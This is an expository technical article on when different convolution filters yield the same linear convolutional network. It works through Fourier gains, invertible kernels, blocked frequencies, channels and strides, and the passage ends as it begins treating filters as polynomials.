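# When different convolution filters give the same network: scaling, invertible kernels and the Fourier view of what can be recovered

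## Filters, frequencies and what it means to recover a network

A convolutional neural network processes a signal, such as a sound recording or a row of pixels, by sliding small arrays of weights, called filters or kernels, along it. At each position, the network multiplies a filter's weights by the signal values they cover and adds the products. The resulting list of sums is the input to the next layer. Training sets the weights, so researchers study the filters to find out what a network has learned. They sometimes try to recover the filters when they can see only the network's outputs.

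Both efforts are difficult for the same reason, because different filters can give the same network. Suppose two layers have one filter each, w₁ = (1, 2) followed by w₂ = (3, 1), with nothing between them. Applying both filters in turn is the same as applying the single filter (3, 7, 2) to any signal. Doubling the first filter and halving the second gives (2, 4) and (1.5, 0.5), but the combined filter is still (3, 7, 2), so the two networks produce the same output for every input.

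### Convolution and its conventions

The operation that combines the two filters is convolution:

(w₁ ∗ w₂)[m] = Σⱼ w₁[j] · w₂[m − j]

In the example, the three entries are 1·3 = 3, 1·1 + 2·3 = 7 and 2·1 = 2. Every product contains exactly one weight from each filter, so multiplying w₁ by any nonzero number λ and dividing w₂ by λ leaves the entries unchanged.

*Geometry of Linear Convolutional Networks* (Kohn, Merkh and colleagues, 2022) studies linear convolutional networks, which are stacks of convolutional layers with no activation function (the nonlinear step that practical networks insert) between them. A stack of any depth acts as one convolution, whose filter is called the end-to-end filter. These networks can represent only linear functions, which makes them weak recognisers, but they are useful here because we can write down exactly which filters are interchangeable.

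A layer with filter w turns the signal x into y[i] = Σⱼ w[j] · x[i − j]. We use the minus sign from here on, but most machine-learning code uses a plus sign, which makes the operation a cross-correlation. For example, the documentation for *Conv1d*, the one-dimensional layer in the software library PyTorch, describes it as "valid cross-correlation". The two operations differ only by reversing the filter. Kohn and colleagues point out that reversing every filter in the network does not change their results, and the end-to-end filter of two cross-correlation layers is still w₁ ∗ w₂. However, anyone comparing recovered weights with a PyTorch file has to reverse the recovered weights first.

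The stride is the number of positions a filter moves between outputs. With stride 2 in the first layer, the second layer receives only every other value, so its weights are spaced two positions apart in the end-to-end filter. For example, (1, 2) and (3, 1) combine to give (3, 6, 1, 2). In general, two layers of widths k₁ and k₂, with stride s₁ in the first, have an end-to-end filter of width k₁ + (k₂ − 1)s₁. Below, all strides are 1 unless stated otherwise.

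A channel is one of the signals that make up a layer's input or output, like the red, green and blue planes of a photograph. PyTorch keeps a separate filter for each pair of input and output channels, and adds up the filtered inputs to produce each output channel. Most of the theory needs only one channel.

Without padding, a filter of width k fits in N − k + 1 positions on a signal of length N, so the output is shorter than the input. Circular convolution joins the end of the signal to its start by taking the index i − j modulo N, so the output keeps length N. Kohn and colleagues show that the choice between the two does not affect the end-to-end filter, as long as that filter fits inside the signal. The matrix of each unpadded layer is the top-left block of a circular layer's matrix, and the product of the circular matrices has the product of the unpadded ones as its top-left block. If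 the signal has length 2, the end-to-end filter (3, 7, 2) is too long, and its last entry wraps round and adds to the first, giving (5, 7).

Zero padding between layers, which is common in image networks, replaces the hidden values just past the edge with zeros, so outputs near the border depend on more than the end-to-end filter.

### The discrete Fourier transform

The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) rewrites a signal of length N as N complex numbers, one for each frequency. Bamieh (2018), in *Discovering Transforms*, defines it as

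x̂[k] = Σₙ x[n] · e^(−2πikn/N), for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1.

For N = 4 the exponentials are just powers of −i, and the four numbers are

- x̂[0] = x[0] + x[1] + x[2] + x[3]
- x̂[1] = x[0] − i·x[1] − x[2] + i·x[3]
- x̂[2] = x[0] − x[1] + x[2] − x[3]
- x̂[3] = x[0] + i·x[1] − x[2] − i·x[3]

Frequency 0 measures the constant part of the signal, and frequency 2 measures the part that alternates in sign from one position to the next. Frequencies 1 and 3 measure waves that complete one cycle over the four positions, in opposite directions. The signal (1, 2, 0, 0) has the DFT (3, 1 − 2i, −1, 1 + 2i).

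That signal is also the filter w₁ with two zeros added, and the DFT of a filter is its frequency response, so each entry is the gain at one frequency. Applying w₁ with circular boundaries to the alternating signal (1, −1, 1, −1) gives (−1, 1, −1, 1), which is the same signal times −1, the response at frequency 2. A constant signal comes out three times as large. At frequency 1 the gain 1 − 2i enlarges the wave by √5, about 2.24, and shifts its phase by about 63 degrees. Bamieh starts from the fact that the matrices of all circular convolutions have these waves as eigenvectors, with the entries of each filter's DFT as the eigenvalues.

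The transform loses no information, because the inverse formula x[n] = (1/N) Σₖ x̂[k] · e^(2πikn/N) recovers the original signal. A filter and its frequency response therefore determine each other.

The convolution theorem follows from the definition. If y = w ∗ x, with circular boundaries, then ŷ[k] = ŵ[k] · x̂[k] at every frequency. To prove it, put the formula for y into the DFT:

ŷ[k] = Σₙ Σₘ w[m] · x[n − m] · e^(−2πikn/N)

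Substituting n = m + r splits the exponential into e^(−2πikm/N) · e^(−2πikr/N). For each fixed m, r runs once through all N positions as n does, because positions wrap round and the exponential takes the same value at r and r + N. The double sum therefore separates into (Σₘ w[m] · e^(−2πikm/N)) · (Σᵣ x[r] · e^(−2πikr/N)), which is ŵ[k] · x̂[k].

The theorem also applies to two filters. The response of w₂ = (3, 1, 0, 0) is (4, 3 − i, 2, 3 + i). Multiplying it entry by entry with the response of w₁ gives (12, 1 − 7i, −2, 1 + 7i), which is the DFT of (3, 7, 2, 0).

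With several channels, the gain at each frequency becomes a matrix with one row per output channel and one column per input channel, and stacking layers multiplies these matrices. *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues, 2022) uses this form for images of height H and width W. Its DFT includes a factor of 1/√(HW), so the product in the theorem should be multiplied by √(HW), but the paper leaves this out. With the unnormalised DFT above, the product needs no correction.

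Real weights restrict the gains. Taking the complex conjugate of e^(−2πikn/N) gives the exponential for frequency N − k, so a real filter satisfies ŵ[N − k] = conjugate of ŵ[k]. In the example, the gain is 1 − 2i at frequency 1 and its conjugate, 1 + 2i, at frequency 3. The gains at frequencies 0 and 2 must be real, while the gain at frequency 1 can be any complex number and determines the gain at frequency 3. The gains therefore have four free real numbers, as many as the filter has weights.

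*Flowification* (2022) sketches a network layer whose weights are set directly in the frequency domain, and notes that the kernel, when transformed back, may not be real or may extend beyond its intended width. Imposing the conjugate symmetry makes the kernel real. Keeping it within its intended width is harder, because a filter with two weights has only two free numbers however long the signal is, so its N gains cannot vary independently.

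### What recovery can mean

A single layer's filter can be recovered without ambiguity, because the output for the impulse (1, 0, 0, 0) lists the filter's weights in order. For continuous signals, *Inability of spatial transformations of CNN feature maps to support invariant recognition* (2020) uses ever narrower bumps in place of the impulse to prove that two single-layer networks that compute the same function have the same filter. With two or more layers, the impulse returns only the end-to-end filter, which leaves the individual layers' filters ambiguous.

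Two sets of layer filters are equivalent if they give the same output for every input. The fiber of a function is the set of all parameter choices that give that function. *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning* (Marchetti, Shahverdi and colleagues, 2025) equates recovering parameters from a function with computing its fiber. For two filters of width 2, the fiber of (3, 7, 2) consists of the pairs λ·(1, 2), (3, 1)/λ and the swapped pairs λ·(3, 1), (1, 2)/λ, for every nonzero λ.

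Parameters are identifiable up to a transformation when the function determines them except for that transformation. The filters in the example are identifiable up to rescaling and exchange. Similarly, in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026), "identifiable" means identifiable up to reordering the units and rescaling them by positive factors. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes global from finite identifiability. An architecture is globally identifiable if the allowed transformations account for the whole fiber, and finitely identifiable if the fiber contains only finitely many alternatives up to those transformations. If rescaling is the only allowed transformation, two width-2 filters are finitely identifiable, with two alternatives.

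These definitions concern generic parameters, meaning all parameters except a set of measure zero. The zero function shows why the exception is necessary, since if w₁ is zero, w₂ can be anything and the fiber is much larger than usual. *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) shows that a linear convolutional network computes zero only when at least one filter is zero. The proof treats filters as polynomials and uses the fact that a product of nonzero polynomials is never zero. This result fails for circular convolution with filters as long as the signal. For example, (1, 1, 1, 1) passes only frequency 0 and (1, −1, 1, −1) passes only frequency 2, so their circular convolution is zero although neither filter is.

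A theorem that holds for generic parameters may not hold for a trained network. Weights drawn at random avoid a set of measure zero with probability one, but training does not draw weights at random. Kohn and colleagues predict that optimised linear convolutional networks will often have repeated filters across layers, and exactly repeated filters are an exceptional case. Before anyone relies on such a theorem for a trained network, they therefore need to check that it covers that network's weights.

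### Inferring weights and interpreting them

Recovering a network's weights and interpreting its filters are separate problems that call for different evidence, though readers of this literature easily confuse them. An investigator who can only query a network has to infer the weights. Outputs alone can at best narrow them to the fiber, the set of all weights that give the same function, and narrowing them further requires other information, such as knowledge of how the network was trained. A researcher who has downloaded the weight file already knows the weights but may not know what the filters mean.

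Suppose the file contains (1, 1) in the first layer and (1, −1) in the second. The network in this file first smooths the signal and then detects edges, as anyone can confirm by reading out the hidden signal. Exchanging the filters reverses the order of these steps, but both versions apply (1, 0, −1) to every input, so the network's overall behaviour does not require smoothing to come first.

In the notebook entry *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), the statistician Cosma Shalizi notes that in a linear network with many units per layer, one can multiply the first layer's weights by any invertible matrix and the second layer's by its inverse and get an equivalent network. If real networks have a similar freedom, Shalizi argues, that is a good reason not to treat single units as standing for single features, since equivalent networks exist in which no one unit does. However, activation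 functions remove much of this freedom. Usevich and colleagues call identifiability critical for interpretability. That seems right, but a filter can be identifiable and still match no description a person would find useful.

### Counting the freedom

We can get a first estimate of the fiber's size by counting unknowns and equations. The weights are the unknowns, and each entry of the end-to-end filter gives one equation.

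Two full-width filters with circular boundaries, each as long as the signal (N samples), have 2N unknown weights. Only N equations constrain them, so N dimensions of freedom remain. By the convolution theorem, the outputs fix only the product ŵ₁[k] · ŵ₂[k] at each frequency k. Gain can therefore move from one layer to the other separately at each frequency, which is equivalent to convolving one layer with an invertible kernel and the other with its inverse. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) study deeper networks of this type, in which L vectors of N weights express a single vector of N numbers. They note that practical filters are usually narrower.

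Narrower filters leave much less freedom. Two filters of widths k₁ and k₂ have k₁ + k₂ unknowns, and the end-to-end filter has k₁ + k₂ − 1 entries. This leaves one free dimension, which rescaling accounts for.

Counting equations can mislead when some of them are redundant, so the argument also needs the fiber-dimension theorem, which Marchetti and colleagues recommend for this purpose. Under this theorem, the dimension of the set of functions a network can express equals the number of parameters minus the dimension of a generic fiber. Achour, Kohn and Rauhut (2025), in *The Riemannian Geometry Associated to Gradient Flows of Linear Convolutional Networks*, give the dimension of that set as Σ(kₗ − 1) + 1, summed over the layers. For two layers this is k₁ + k₂ − 1, which matches the simple count. For L layers, the generic fiber therefore has L − 1 dimensions, one for each independent rescaling.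 Kohn and colleagues prove the stronger result that, at stride one, the fiber of every nonzero end-to-end filter, not just a generic one, consists of finitely many families, each generated by rescaling. The number of families depends on how the end-to-end filter factors as a polynomial.

Between the extremes, circular boundaries produce a gradual transition. Once k₁ + k₂ − 1 exceeds N, the end-to-end filter wraps round and supplies only N equations, and each further weight adds a dimension of freedom. For a signal of length 32:

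| Filter widths | Unknown weights | Equations | Dimensions of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 16 and 17 | 33 | 32 | 1 |
| 20 and 20 | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| 32 and 32 | 64 | 32 | 32 |

Someone who knows that both filters have width 3 still has to determine one scale factor and choose from a short list of candidates. Without a limit on the widths, the same outputs leave 32 numbers undetermined.

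## Full-width filters: finding every equivalent set, frequency by frequency

All networks here are linear and have circular boundaries. Their outputs determine only the product of the layers' gains at each frequency, so we can list all the equivalent full-width filters one frequency at a time.

### Moving a kernel between layers

Take an invertible kernel g and write g⁻¹ for the kernel that undoes it, so that g ∗ g⁻¹ is the impulse (1, 0, …, 0). Convolve the first filter with g and the second with g⁻¹. The order of circular convolutions does not matter, so

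(g ∗ w₁) ∗ (g⁻¹ ∗ w₂) = (g ∗ g⁻¹) ∗ (w₁ ∗ w₂) = w₁ ∗ w₂.

The end-to-end filter stays the same, and the new pair is equivalent to the old one.

At frequency k, g multiplies the signal by ĝ[k], so g⁻¹ has to multiply it by 1/ĝ[k]. The inverse therefore exists exactly when ĝ has no zeros. The same rule holds for images, since *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2018) shows that a circular layer's eigenvalues are then the entries of the kernel's two-dimensional Fourier transform. The inverse DFT of the reciprocals 1/ĝ[k] is g⁻¹. Li (2023), in *Invertible Convolution with Symmetric Paddings*, uses this division to recover a convolutional layer's input from its output. If g is real, so is g⁻¹, because the reciprocals of conjugate numbers are conjugate.

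For example, on a signal of length 4, the filter w₁ = (1, 1, 1, 0) adds three neighbouring values, and w₂ = (1, −1, 0, 0) subtracts the previous value from each value. Their convolution is w₁ ∗ w₂ = (1, 0, 0, −1).

Let g = (2, 1, 0, 0). Its gains are (3, 2 − i, 1, 2 + i), with reciprocals (1/3, (2 + i)/5, 1, (2 − i)/5). The inverse DFT of the reciprocals is g⁻¹ = (8, −4, 2, −1)/15. As a check, the entries of g ∗ g⁻¹ are (16 − 1)/15 = 1, (−8 + 8)/15 = 0, (4 − 4)/15 = 0 and (−2 + 2)/15 = 0.

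Convolving with g means doubling a filter and adding a copy shifted by one position, so

g ∗ w₁ = (2, 2, 2, 0) + (0, 1, 1, 1) = (2, 3, 3, 1).

Convolving g⁻¹ with w₂ means subtracting a shifted copy of g⁻¹ from itself:

g⁻¹ ∗ w₂ = (8, −4, 2, −1)/15 − (−1, 8, −4, 2)/15 = (3, −4, 2, −1)/5.

The entries of the new end-to-end filter are (6 − 3 + 6 − 4)/5 = 1, (−8 + 9 − 3 + 2)/5 = 0, (4 − 12 + 9 − 1)/5 = 0 and (−2 + 6 − 12 + 3)/5 = −1, as before. In the frequency domain, the same calculation takes one multiplication per column:

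| Response of | Frequency 0 | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 3 | −i | 1 | i |
| w₂ | 0 | 1 + i | 2 | 1 − i |
| g | 3 | 2 − i | 1 | 2 + i |
| g ∗ w₁ | 9 | −1 − 2i | 1 | −1 + 2i |
| g⁻¹ ∗ w₂ | 0 | (1 + 3i)/5 | 2 | (1 − 3i)/5 |
| Either end-to-end filter | 0 | 1 − i | 2 | 1 + i |

The filter (3, −4, 2, −1)/5 does not look like the difference between two neighbouring values, and it has four nonzero weights where w₂ had two. Inverses usually spread over the whole signal like this, so a limit on filter width rules out most of them.

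### When invertible kernels are the whole freedom

Invertible kernels account for every equivalent pair as long as the end-to-end response has no zeros. To prove this, suppose that (w₁, w₂) and (w₁′, w₂′) have the same end-to-end filter v, and that v̂[k] ≠ 0 at every frequency. Each v̂[k] is a product of two gains, so none of the four filters has a zero gain anywhere. Define

ĝ[k] = ŵ₁′[k] / ŵ₁[k].

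These numbers are nonzero and have the conjugate symmetry of a real filter, so they are the response of a real invertible kernel g, and w₁′ = g ∗ w₁. For the second layer,

ŵ₂′[k] = v̂[k] / ŵ₁′[k] = ŵ₁[k] · ŵ₂[k] / (ĝ[k] · ŵ₁[k]) = ŵ₂[k] / ĝ[k],

so w₂′ = g⁻¹ ∗ w₂. No other kernel links the two pairs, because the formula for ĝ leaves no choice. The fiber of v therefore contains exactly one pair for each invertible kernel. In the language of group theory it is a single orbit, meaning that the invertible kernels carry any one of its members to all the others.

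For L layers, convolving each layer l's filter with a kernel uₗ leaves the network's function unchanged if u₁ ∗ u₂ ∗ … ∗ u_L is the impulse. The first L − 1 kernels can be any invertible ones, and they determine the last. Each kernel has N weights, so the fiber has N(L − 1) real dimensions. A five-layer network on a signal of length 32 has 160 weights. The function fixes 32 combinations of them, leaving 128 dimensions free.

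The fiber can have several disconnected pieces. For even N, the gains at frequencies 0 and N/2 are real, and a real gain cannot change sign continuously without passing through zero. With two layers, the fiber therefore has four separate pieces, one for each combination of signs at these two frequencies. For example, the pairs (w₁, w₂) and (−w₁, −w₂) are equivalent, but no continuous path of equivalent filters joins them.

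The count also covers networks that end in a weighted sum, such as those of Gunasekar and colleagues, which have L − 1 full-width convolutional layers followed by an output layer with N weights. In the Fourier basis, each frequency passes through L gains, and the output layer supplies the last one, so it counts as one more filter. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) calls these networks "full-length" and also considers versions with shorter convolutional filters but a full-length output layer. If one filter of width k comes before such an output layer and its response has no zeros, any other width-k filter whose response has no zeros can replace it, because changing the output weights can compensate, which leaves k dimensions of freedom.

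Choosing g = w₁⁻¹ turns the pair (w₁, w₂) into the impulse followed by v, so the first layer leaves its input unchanged and the second applies the whole filter. By the same reasoning, any invertible kernel can be the first filter of a pair in the orbit.

The same difficulty arises in blind deconvolution, where signal-processing researchers try to recover two unknown signals from their convolution. *Identifiability Scaling Laws in Bilinear Inverse Problems* (Choudhary and Mitra, 2014) calls a pair identifiable if every other solution is a rescaling of it. Full-width filters fail this test on any signal longer than one sample. *A Unified Framework for Identifiability Analysis in Bilinear Inverse Problems* (Li, Lee and Bresler, 2015) requires uniqueness only up to a chosen group of transformations. Full-width filters whose end-to-end response has no zeros pass this weaker test when the group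 is the invertible kernels, but passing means very little here, because the outputs then determine only that w₁ is invertible.

### Scalings, shifts and other phase changes

Rescaling is the special case g = (λ, 0, …, 0), whose gain is λ at every frequency.

Shifting a filter by d positions is the same as convolving it with an impulse at position d, which has the frequency response ĝ[k] = e^(−2πikd/N). This gain has magnitude one at every frequency, and its phase falls in proportion to k. In the example, g = (0, 1, 0, 0) has the response (1, −i, −1, i). It moves w₁ forward one position to (0, 1, 1, 1), and its inverse moves w₂ back one position to (−1, 0, 0, 1). The convolution of the two filters is still (1, 0, 0, −1).

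A shift is one kind of all-pass kernel. Others change the phase at each frequency separately, subject to conjugate symmetry. The kernel (1, −1, 1, 1)/2 has the response (1, i, 1, −i), so it shifts the wave at frequency 1 by a quarter of a cycle and leaves frequencies 0 and 2 unchanged. It changes w₁ to (3, 1, 1, 1)/2, and its inverse (1, 1, 1, −1)/2 changes w₂ to (1, 0, 0, −1). The original first filter might be described as a three-point sum and the new one as a spike on a constant background. Yet the squared weights add up to 3 in both versions of the first filter and to 2 in both versions of the second, so a penalty on squared weights is the same for both pairs.

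Most of these transformations fall outside the symmetries that researchers usually look for. *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks* counts only reordering and rescaling of hidden units as symmetries. It proves that for linear convolutional networks without wrap-around, the only such symmetries multiply the layers by constants whose product is one. Under the same definition, circular boundaries add only shifts. To see why, let the first filter be the impulse. The reordered and rescaled layer must still be a convolution, and the only convolutions that reorder and rescale positions are scaled shifts. A search over reorderings and rescalings would therefore find one continuous degree of freedom per pair of adjacent layers and miss the other N − 1.

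### When a layer blocks a frequency

The converse assumed that the end-to-end response has no zeros. The example violates this assumption, because the weights of w₂ add up to zero and it therefore blocks frequency 0. No input can reveal the gain of w₁ there, so anyone can add the same constant to all four weights of w₁ without changing the output. Subtracting 1 gives (0, 0, 0, −1), and

(0, 0, 0, −1) ∗ (1, −1, 0, 0) = (1, 0, 0, −1).

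The new filter shifts the signal and reverses its sign, whereas w₁ sums three values. The new filter's response is (−1, −i, 1, i), which differs from that of w₁ only at frequency 0, where w₁ has a gain of 3.

The invertible kernel (2, −1, −1, −1)/3 can still make this particular change. It has gain −1/3 at frequency 0 and gain 1 at every other frequency. It turns w₁ into (0, 0, 0, −1), and its inverse leaves w₂ unchanged because w₂ has no component at frequency 0.

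Subtracting 3/4 instead gives (1, 1, 1, −3)/4, which has gain 0 at frequency 0, so both layers now block that frequency. No invertible kernel can make this change, because it would have to multiply the gain of 3 by a nonzero number and get 0. The kernel (3, −1, −1, −1)/4 does make the change, but it is not invertible, and no kernel can reverse the change. Exchanging w₁ and w₂ also gives an equivalent pair that no invertible kernel can reach, because the first layer would then block frequency 0 instead of the second. When the end-to-end response has no zeros, exchanging the layers is the same as applying the invertible kernel g = w₂ ∗ w₁⁻¹.

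If the two layers have gains a and b at frequency 0, matching the outputs requires only that ab = 0. The solutions form two lines, a = 0 and b = 0, that cross at the origin. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, give this as their simplest example of a fiber with several components. An invertible kernel replaces (a, b) by (ĝ[0]·a, b/ĝ[0]), which moves a point along its line but never onto or off the origin. There are therefore three orbits, depending on whether only the first layer, only the second layer or both block the frequency.

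Any nonempty subset of the L layers can block a frequency, so one blocked frequency gives 2^L − 1 orbits. With m blocked frequencies, counting each conjugate pair as one, there are (2^L − 1)^m orbits. The fiber's dimension is still N(L − 1), because ab = 0 describes a one-dimensional set, just as ab = 2 does.

A non-invertible kernel g, whose frequency response is zero at one or more frequencies, can link equivalent filters only if the network already blocks those frequencies. For example, the kernel (1, 1, 0, 0) has the response (2, 1 − i, 0, 1 + i), so it removes the alternating signal at frequency 2. Convolving w₁ with it gives (1, 2, 2, 1), which has a gain of 0 at that frequency. The end-to-end gain there has to be 2, and no second filter can produce that from a first-layer gain of 0.

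Without wrap-around the problem does not arise in this form, because nonzero filters then never convolve to zero.

### Several channels

With several channels, the gain of a layer at each frequency is a matrix, and stacking layers multiplies these matrices. For an n × n image each layer has n² of them, as *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) shows. For two layers, the end-to-end matrix is

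V̂[k] = Ŵ₂[k] · Ŵ₁[k].

If the hidden layer has c channels, choose an invertible c × c matrix G[k] at each frequency and replace the two factors by

Ŵ₁′[k] = G[k] · Ŵ₁[k] and Ŵ₂′[k] = Ŵ₂[k] · G[k]⁻¹.

The product does not change. For the new filters to be real, G[N − k] must be the conjugate of G[k], so G[0] must be real, as must G[N/2] when N is even. Together the matrices contain Nc² free real numbers, or 2,048 for eight hidden channels on a signal of length 32.

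Using the same real matrix g at every frequency gives the exchange that Shalizi describes for fully connected linear networks. It mixes channels only within each position, so the filters keep their widths. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) shows that a first-layer bias b₁ then becomes gb₁. When the matrices differ between frequencies, the filters spread out and the bias becomes G[0]b₁, because a bias is constant along the signal and has only a frequency-0 part.

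The inserted matrices are the only freedom if V̂[k] has rank c at every frequency. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. More generally, Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019) prove in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* that if the rank of a product of matrices equals the width of every hidden layer, then all ways of factoring the product differ only by inserted invertible matrices. They work with real matrices, but the same argument holds for complex ones.

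With two layers, the rows of V̂[k] are combinations of the rows of Ŵ₁[k]. If V̂[k] has rank c, the c rows of Ŵ₁[k] must be independent and span the same space as the rows of V̂[k]. The same holds for any other first factor Ŵ₁′[k], so exactly one invertible matrix G[k] satisfies Ŵ₁′[k] = G[k] · Ŵ₁[k]. Since the two products are equal, Ŵ₂′[k] · G[k] · Ŵ₁[k] = Ŵ₂[k] · Ŵ₁[k]. The rows of Ŵ₁[k] are independent, so we can cancel Ŵ₁[k] on the right, which gives Ŵ₂′[k] = Ŵ₂[k] · G[k]⁻¹. With one channel, the rank condition means that v̂ has no zeros.

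Many practical architectures cannot satisfy the condition. Godfrey and colleagues note that the rank at each frequency is at most the smallest number of channels in any layer, including the input and output. A network that maps three colour channels to 64 hidden channels therefore has rank at most 3, but the condition requires rank 64.

Two networks can compute the same function even when no invertible G relates them. Suppose that at some frequency there are one input channel, two hidden channels and two output channels, and that the first layer sends the input only to the first hidden channel. The second layer's gains on the empty hidden channel then have no effect. They can be chosen so that the second layer's matrix is the identity, which has rank 2, or they can all be zero, which leaves a matrix of rank 1. An invertible G cannot turn one matrix into the other because it preserves rank.

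The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. For example, with one input channel, one output channel and two hidden channels, the rank is only 1, but all two-layer factorizations form one orbit if the response has no zeros.

With several channels, a blocked frequency can also add dimensions. Suppose two real 2 × 2 matrices must have a fixed product. If that product is invertible, the set of possible pairs has four dimensions, one for each entry of G. If the product is zero, the set has five dimensions, because choosing a first matrix of rank 1 takes three numbers and choosing a second matrix that vanishes on its output takes two more. Other parts of the same fiber, such as the one where the first matrix is zero and the second is arbitrary, have only four. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi observe that such fibers typically have many components of different dimensions, and derive formulas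 for the largest dimension and the number of components that attain it.

### Strides

A stride of s in the first layer keeps only every s-th output, so the hidden signal h has N/s values and N/s frequencies (assuming that s divides N). Frequencies that differ by a multiple of N/s look identical at the positions that remain, and their contributions add up:

ĥ[k] = (1/s) Σᵣ ŵ₁[k + rN/s] · x̂[k + rN/s], with r running from 0 to s − 1.

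The second layer multiplies ĥ[k] by a single gain, ŵ₂[k]. If that gain is divided by ĝ[k], all s first-layer gains in the sum must be multiplied by the same ĝ[k] to keep the output unchanged. There are therefore N/s gains to choose instead of N. In the position domain, g is a kernel of length N/s. The second filter is convolved with the inverse of g, and the first filter is convolved with g after s − 1 zeros are inserted between the weights of g.

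For N = 4 and s = 2, let w₁ = (1, 1, 1, 0) again, and let the second filter, which acts on the two hidden values, be (3, 1). Let g = (2, 1), whose inverse on two positions is (2, −1)/3. Spreading g over four positions gives (2, 0, 1, 0), with gains (3, 1, 3, 1). The new filters are (3, 2, 3, 1) and (5, −1)/3, and the original and new pairs both have the end-to-end filter (4, 3, 4, 1). The earlier kernel (2, 1, 0, 0) would not work here because its gain is 3 at frequency 0 and 1 at frequency 2. The stride combines these two frequencies before the second layer, which therefore cannot undo their different gains.

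The stride also weakens the condition for the converse, which now requires at least one nonzero end-to-end gain in each set of s frequencies that merge. ŵ₂[k] is then nonzero, so the ratio of the two second-layer gains determines ĝ[k] for the whole set.

Strided layers fit the matrix description if we treat each frequency that the stride merges as a separate input channel. Senderovich, Bulatova and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, regroup frequencies in this way to compute the singular values of strided layers. For an n × n image and a stride of s, their method leaves n/s frequencies in each direction, so a stride of 2 leaves a quarter of the original frequencies.

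In deeper single-channel networks, each hidden signal adds as many dimensions of freedom as it has positions. A three-layer network on a signal of length 32, with stride 2 in the first two layers, has hidden signals of lengths 16 and 8 and therefore 24 dimensions of freedom. Without strides, it would have 64. A stride in the last layer does not change the count because no hidden signal comes after it.

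### Testing whether two linear networks are equivalent

The test compares end-to-end responses, so the two networks can differ in depth, filters and number of hidden channels. They must have the same input size and the same output size.

1. Put both networks in the same convention. Reverse the filters of any cross-correlation layers, use the same DFT normalisation, and add zeros to each filter until it is as long as the signal that it acts on.
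2. Compute the DFT of every filter and, at each frequency, multiply the gains or matrices in order, with the last layer on the left. With strides, first replace each later filter by its spread-out version on the original signal, and check that the total strides agree.
3. Compare the products at frequencies 0 to N/2. Conjugate symmetry takes care of the rest. The networks are equivalent exactly when all the products agree.
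4. To find out whether an invertible kernel links two equivalent two-layer networks, divide the first-layer gains, ĝ[k] = ŵ₁′[k]/ŵ₁[k]. If only one of the two gains is zero at some frequency, no invertible kernel exists. If both are zero, use the second layer's gains instead, ĝ[k] = ŵ₂[k]/ŵ₂′[k], with the same rule. If all four are zero, any nonzero value will do. With several channels and rank c, solve Ŵ₁′[k] = G[k] · Ŵ₁[k] for G[k].

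Computed products never agree exactly, so step 3 needs a tolerance. At stride one, the natural measure is the largest difference between the two responses at any frequency. With several channels, it is the largest singular value of any of the difference matrices. This measure equals the largest output error that an input of unit length (the square root of the sum of its squared values) can cause. Step 4 is more sensitive to rounding errors, because dividing by a gain close to zero magnifies them. Li found that numerical errors accumulate when inverting a stack of layers, and that double precision helps.

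Applied to pairs from the length-4 example at stride one, with (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) as the reference, the test gives these results:

| First filter | Second filter | Equivalent? | Invertible kernel from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3, 3, 1) | (3, −4, 2, −1)/5 | Yes | (2, 1, 0, 0) |
| (0, 0, 0, −1) | (1, −1, 0, 0) | Yes | (2, −1, −1, −1)/3 |
| (1, 1, 1, −3)/4 | (1, −1, 0, 0) | Yes | None |
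| (1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 0) | Yes | None |
| (1, 2, 2, 1) | (1, −1, 0, 0) | No | None |

The last pair has the end-to-end filter (0, 1, 0, −1). Its response differs most from the reference at frequency 2, where the gain is 0 instead of 2, so the difference is easiest to see with the alternating signal (1, −1, 1, −1).

The frequency-by-frequency test depends on how the convolution handles boundaries. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) notes that zero padding changes the structure of a layer's matrix, so the Fourier transform no longer diagonalises it. Some kinds of mirror padding are easier to handle. Li treats them as circular convolution on a signal extended by its own reflection, and finds that 7 of 20 combinations of signal and kernel symmetry allow an exact inverse. For linear networks with zero padding, the safe test is to feed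 each network an impulse at every position of every input channel and compare all the outputs. If the networks have biases, the test first subtracts each network's output for the zero input and compares those zero-input outputs separately.

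## Short filters: factoring the end-to-end filter

Limiting filter width rules out most of the invertible kernels that link full-width filters, because the inverse of a short kernel is usually long. For example, on a signal of length N, the inverse of (1, a, 0, …, 0) has entries (−a)ⁿ/(1 − (−a)ᴺ) for n = 0, …, N − 1, which are all nonzero when a ≠ 0.

Similarly, if an invertible kernel g has more than one nonzero weight and spans k positions from the first to the last, its inverse g⁻¹ must span at least N − k + 2 positions. On a signal of length 32, the inverse of a width-3 kernel therefore spans at least 31. To prove the bound, suppose that g⁻¹ spans k′ positions and that k + k′ − 1 ≤ N. Then convolving g with g⁻¹ involves no wrap-around, and the first and last entries of the result are each a product of two nonzero weights. The result has at least two nonzero entries, so it cannot be the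 impulse.

Convolving w₁ with g and w₂ with g⁻¹ therefore usually makes at least one of the filters too wide. The exceptions are kernels whose long tails cancel in the convolution with these particular filters. We can find these kernels by writing the filters as polynomials.

### Filters as polynomials

Use the weights of a filter of width k as the coefficients of a polynomial of degree k − 1:

W(x) = w[0]·xᵏ⁻¹ + w[1]·xᵏ⁻² + … + w[k − 1]

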